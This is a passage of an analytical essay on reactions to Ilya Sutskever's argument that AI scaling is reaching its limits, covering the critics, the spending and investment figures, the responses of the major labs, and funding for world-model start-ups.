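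Marcus was right about some of the overlap, including the emphasis on poor generalization. Sutskever's complaint that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" is nearly the same as one Marcus credits to the linguist Emily Bender.

But Marcus worked partly from other people's summaries, and he credited Sutskever with being open to neurosymbolic methods and wanting "new inductive constraints". Neither term is in the transcript. On built-in structure, Sutskever argued nearly the opposite of Marcus about mathematics and programming, though the two are closer on vision, movement and emotion. Marcus has also argued for years against the kind of confidence Sutskever showed when he told Patel there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

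Other writers saw a victory for Yann LeCun. In Ojha's *The Man Who Can't Be Moved*, LeCun stands alone on an island for years until, after the interview, "the wind changed". LeCun had already criticized scaling independently of Sutskever. Business Insider's *AI scaling 'must be pushed to the maximum'* quotes him as saying in April 2025 that "most interesting problems scale extremely badly". NYU's *Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry Is Heading Toward a “Dead End”* (2026) summarizes a later New York Times interview in which he said that the emphasis on language models could stall the development of really intelligent systems.

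Sutskever and LeCun agree that more scale won't be enough. LeCun has a replacement in mind, a system that learns how the physical world works, partly from video. Sutskever named no replacement, and nothing he said to Patel rules out a learner built on top of a language model.

The concession was also smaller than it looked. As OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, Sutskever had already told Patel that the existing approach probably wasn't quite the final form of AGI. In 2025, he added that companies should already be looking for the next approach.

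### A trillion dollars

Marcus put the cost of the field's detour at roughly a trillion dollars, which he called a back-of-the-envelope estimate. He thought the damage could spread to pension funds, banks and the wider economy if investors lost faith. He quoted a report in The Atlantic that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would have spent $560 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2024 and 2025, and earned $35 billion from AI.

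He also suggested that investors might carry on anyway because of how venture capital firms are paid. They usually charge their clients about 2% of a fund each year. A firm that raises $1 billion and charges 2% for ten years collects $200 million even if every company it backs fails. Large, plausible bets on scale help firms raise large funds, so the people choosing the bets can do well while their clients lose. This is a fair point, but it applies just as much to bets on a company like SSI, which is valued at $32 billion and has no product.

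On 2 December, ArnoldIT's blog post *AI-Yai-Yai* (2025), subtitled "Two Wizards Unload on What VCs and Consultants Ignore", drew a similar warning from Sutskever and LeCun together. The post commented on another article about the two men, with a title about the end of "Just Add GPUs".

Sutskever expected the spending to bring in "stupendous" revenue, and he never told Patel that it was a waste. A data centre can also run whatever model comes next, so the buildings and power lines will still be useful if he is right that a new idea is needed. The chips are a riskier purchase because they lose value as faster ones appear.

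The figures from 2025 were soon out of date. Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as The Atlantic's estimate for five much larger companies over two years. Costs have also grown, and Marcus's warning about a crash may still come true. But in arguing that the money was wasted, he assumed that AGI would be its only worthwhile product, and customers are evidently willing to pay for AI that falls short of that.

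### Five to twenty years, on what grounds?

Another group of readers complained that Sutskever had predicted a machine that learns like a person without explaining how anyone would build it. Patel asked him twice. Sutskever first talked about the value function, which doesn't explain how a person learns so much from so little, and then declined to answer.

Critics asked why Sutskever had said 5 to 20 years and not 5 to 20 months, or 50 to 200 years. People who expect scaling to produce AGI can at least extrapolate from past results, but someone who thinks an unknown principle is missing can't, because nobody can say how long it will take to discover. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former supervisor, gave the same range of 5 to 20 years in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Taken literally, his forecast slipped by a year every year, though he probably meant it loosely, as "fairly soon".

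Successful researchers can make bad forecasts. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do their work better, but hospitals still employ them. Sutskever's main argument is that people prove efficient learning is possible. That is a good reason to look for the principle behind it, but not a basis for predicting when researchers will find it.

### Was he promoting his own company?

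SSI has far less money than its rivals, so its prospects depend on ideas mattering more than size. Bytepawn's article described Sutskever, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman as all "shaped by the positions they occupy". Less charitable readers suspected that SSI had no special ideas and that its secrecy hid this.

Sutskever's public opinion of scaling moved in the same direction as his financial interest. In 2023, when he worked for the company that had gained most from scaling, he told Patel that the existing approach would go "really, really far". His defenders can point out that he had questioned the scaling recipe before the 2025 interview, to Reuters in November 2024 and at NeurIPS a month later, but he had founded SSI in June 2024 and so already had the same interest as in 2025.

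That doesn't show whether the doubts or the company came first. A scientist who begins to doubt the scaling recipe has a good reason to start a company that tries something else. The evidence had also changed by late 2024, when there were reports of disappointing new models at several companies.

His refusal to sell SSI to Meta is better evidence of sincerity. A sale would have brought him a great deal of cash and passed the risk to someone else. He may have refused for other reasons, such as wanting to control how the technology is used, but a founder who privately thought his ideas were worthless would probably have accepted. He also holds OpenAI shares, which would lose value if investors stopped believing in scale.

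He also conceded to Patel that rivals with more compute had a real advantage and that SSI's ideas might turn out to be wrong, admissions that a sales pitch usually leaves out.

All of this is relevant to whether Sutskever believed what he said, but it can't show that he was right. The people who disagree with him have interests too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have committed enormous sums to compute, and Marcus's reputation depends partly on scaling falling short.

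Better evidence could help settle both questions. If a 2023 message surfaced in which Sutskever doubted scaling, it would show that he held the view when it was against his interest. The lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI has already made some internal documents public. To test whether he was right, a large company could train two models with the same recipe, one with ten times the compute, and publish how many examples each needs to learn an unfamiliar job. His diagnosis would look much stronger if both needed about the same number, while a far lower number for the larger model would be strong evidence against it.

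### What the larger laboratories said

On 1 December, within a week of Sutskever's interview, Core Memory released *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen said OpenAI had spent half a year "supercharging" its pretraining and could now easily compete with Gemini 3 in that area. He probably wasn't replying to Sutskever, because the host mentions that they were talking a few days after Gemini 3 came out, which was probably before Sutskever's interview was public.

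Chen's account of how OpenAI uses its computers partly supports Sutskever and partly undermines him. Every month or two, Chen and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 research projects and decide which get compute. An even split of OpenAI's estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year for experiments would give each project at most $20 million. That is the fragmentation Sutskever described to Patel, but the ranking is meant to avoid an even split.

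Chen also said that exploring new ideas takes more of OpenAI's compute than training the model it eventually releases, and that the company is "always trying to figure out what that next paradigm is". If so, OpenAI was already doing what Sutskever recommended, with far more hardware than he had. Chen gave the example of reasoning models, which OpenAI had bet on more than two years earlier, when pretraining was working well and the idea was unpopular. Sutskever had led some of the early work on them, though Chen didn't mention this in that answer.

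Chen was still defending pretraining in June 2026. Asked whether it was dead, he told Latent Space that "we've always found some kind of technique" to get past each limit, either better engineering or a new research insight. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in remarks reported by R&D World that a model with better pretraining makes fewer mistakes when it later learns by trial and error, so every stage after pretraining goes faster. He described a new pretraining run, code-named Spud, as the result of perhaps two years of research, so he, like Chen, was not defending the simple recipe of adding more text and chips.

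Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early December 2025 that "we must push" the scaling of current systems "to the maximum". Business Insider contrasted this with LeCun's view and didn't mention Sutskever. Hassabis thought scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. In an interview with Big Technology, he again leaned towards thinking that new ideas were needed, but he rejected LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. He said Google could pursue both scaling and new ideas "with maximum force".

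Hassabis's position is closer to Sutskever's than the headlines suggest. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, an essay on his remarks, says they "dovetail" with Sutskever's. If anything, Hassabis then grew more confident in current methods. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him in 2026 as putting the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. In May 2026 he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*) that AGI could arrive within four years, a forecast that reflected growing confidence in the industry's technical path.

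Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closest to replying directly, because Patel put much the same argument to him in February 2026. He disagreed with Sutskever most clearly of the three companies' leaders, as he expected broad training and long prompts to be enough for most purposes.

### Did anyone spend less?

The companies kept spending. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, sales would grow a hundredfold in about five years, an increase that Sutskever doubted would transform everything.

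That growth is slower than in 2023, when the figure rose roughly sixfold in a year. But the slowdown began well before the interview, so Sutskever can't have caused it. Companies also order chips and plan data centres far in advance, so Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-2026, mostly reflect decisions made before he spoke.

More recent financing supports the same conclusion. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called *the biggest IPO ever*. Reuters reported in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and thought that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. This is a sounder version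 of the business writers' warning, because even if scaling works, a company can default if the profits arrive too late.

None of this shows that the companies still believe in the recipe Sutskever criticized, because they can use the same chips to pretrain a larger model, run reinforcement learning, test new ideas or serve customers. Epoch AI found in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Higher spending on computers is therefore consistent with what Sutskever said, though it contradicts the headline.

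### Money for other ideas

Investors also put substantial sums into companies that are trying something other than larger language models. Transformer reports these amounts, all raised in 2026 or shortly before:

| Company | What it is trying | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models that plan actions | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
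| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models that generate 3D scenes | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

A world model predicts how a situation will change, for example after an action. LeCun's version compresses its input into a more abstract description and predicts that, rather than every pixel of a video. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself without studying human games, and he wants to apply the same principle far more widely. Cao thinks language models can only recombine what they have stored, and he compares them to a net that always has some small holes, however densely woven.

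As early evidence, Cao's company offered a design for a strong, light, flexible sheet based on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor each gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the result didn't require a new kind of model.

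The world-model companies may also end up scaling. Odyssey's chief executive compares today's world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019. Transformer expects them to need much more data before they improve as GPT-3 did. Some start-ups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with a camera strapped to their foreheads.

Together the five companies raised at least $3.3 billion, about 4% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. According to the essay on Hassabis's remarks, most of the field's money still goes into scaling models, and very little into the new science he says may be necessary. These amounts support that complaint, but they exclude what the large laboratories spend on their own research.

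Those laboratories have also said more about new methods. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new designs for AI models. Ernest Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning* reports that Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, calls continual learning the core of what the company is building towards. Pachocki traces the idea back to GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt, which he says has driven the scaling of OpenAI's models ever since. Sutskever wants a system that keeps what it learns on the job, so the two men may be describing quite different plans as continual learning.

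### Influence or coincidence?

Judging by the dates, Sutskever probably did not start this turn to research. LeCun had been arguing for his approach for years, and his plan to leave Meta was public before the interview came out. World Labs was founded in 2024. Silver argued for learning from experience in an April 2025 essay with Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Google presented HOPE, its experiment in continual learning, in the same month as the interview, but must have been working on it for months.

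Sutton has since founded Oak Lab, a company centered on continual learning, with his former student Khurram Javed. He would have pursued the idea without Sutskever's suggestion. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says "I'm not weird. The field is weird," because he thinks all learning is continual and shouldn't need a special name.

Most likely, several experienced researchers noticed the same weaknesses at about the same time. The interview may still have helped them raise money, since investors had now heard a co-founder of OpenAI say that the field needed new ideas. In March 2026 AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked that within six months every company would call itself a world model to attract funding, which suggests that investors' tastes were changing quickly. But LeBrun was talking about world models, which Sutskever hadn't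 mentioned to Patel. Transformer quotes Sutskever's account of the two ages but doesn't say that he prompted any of these companies or their backers.
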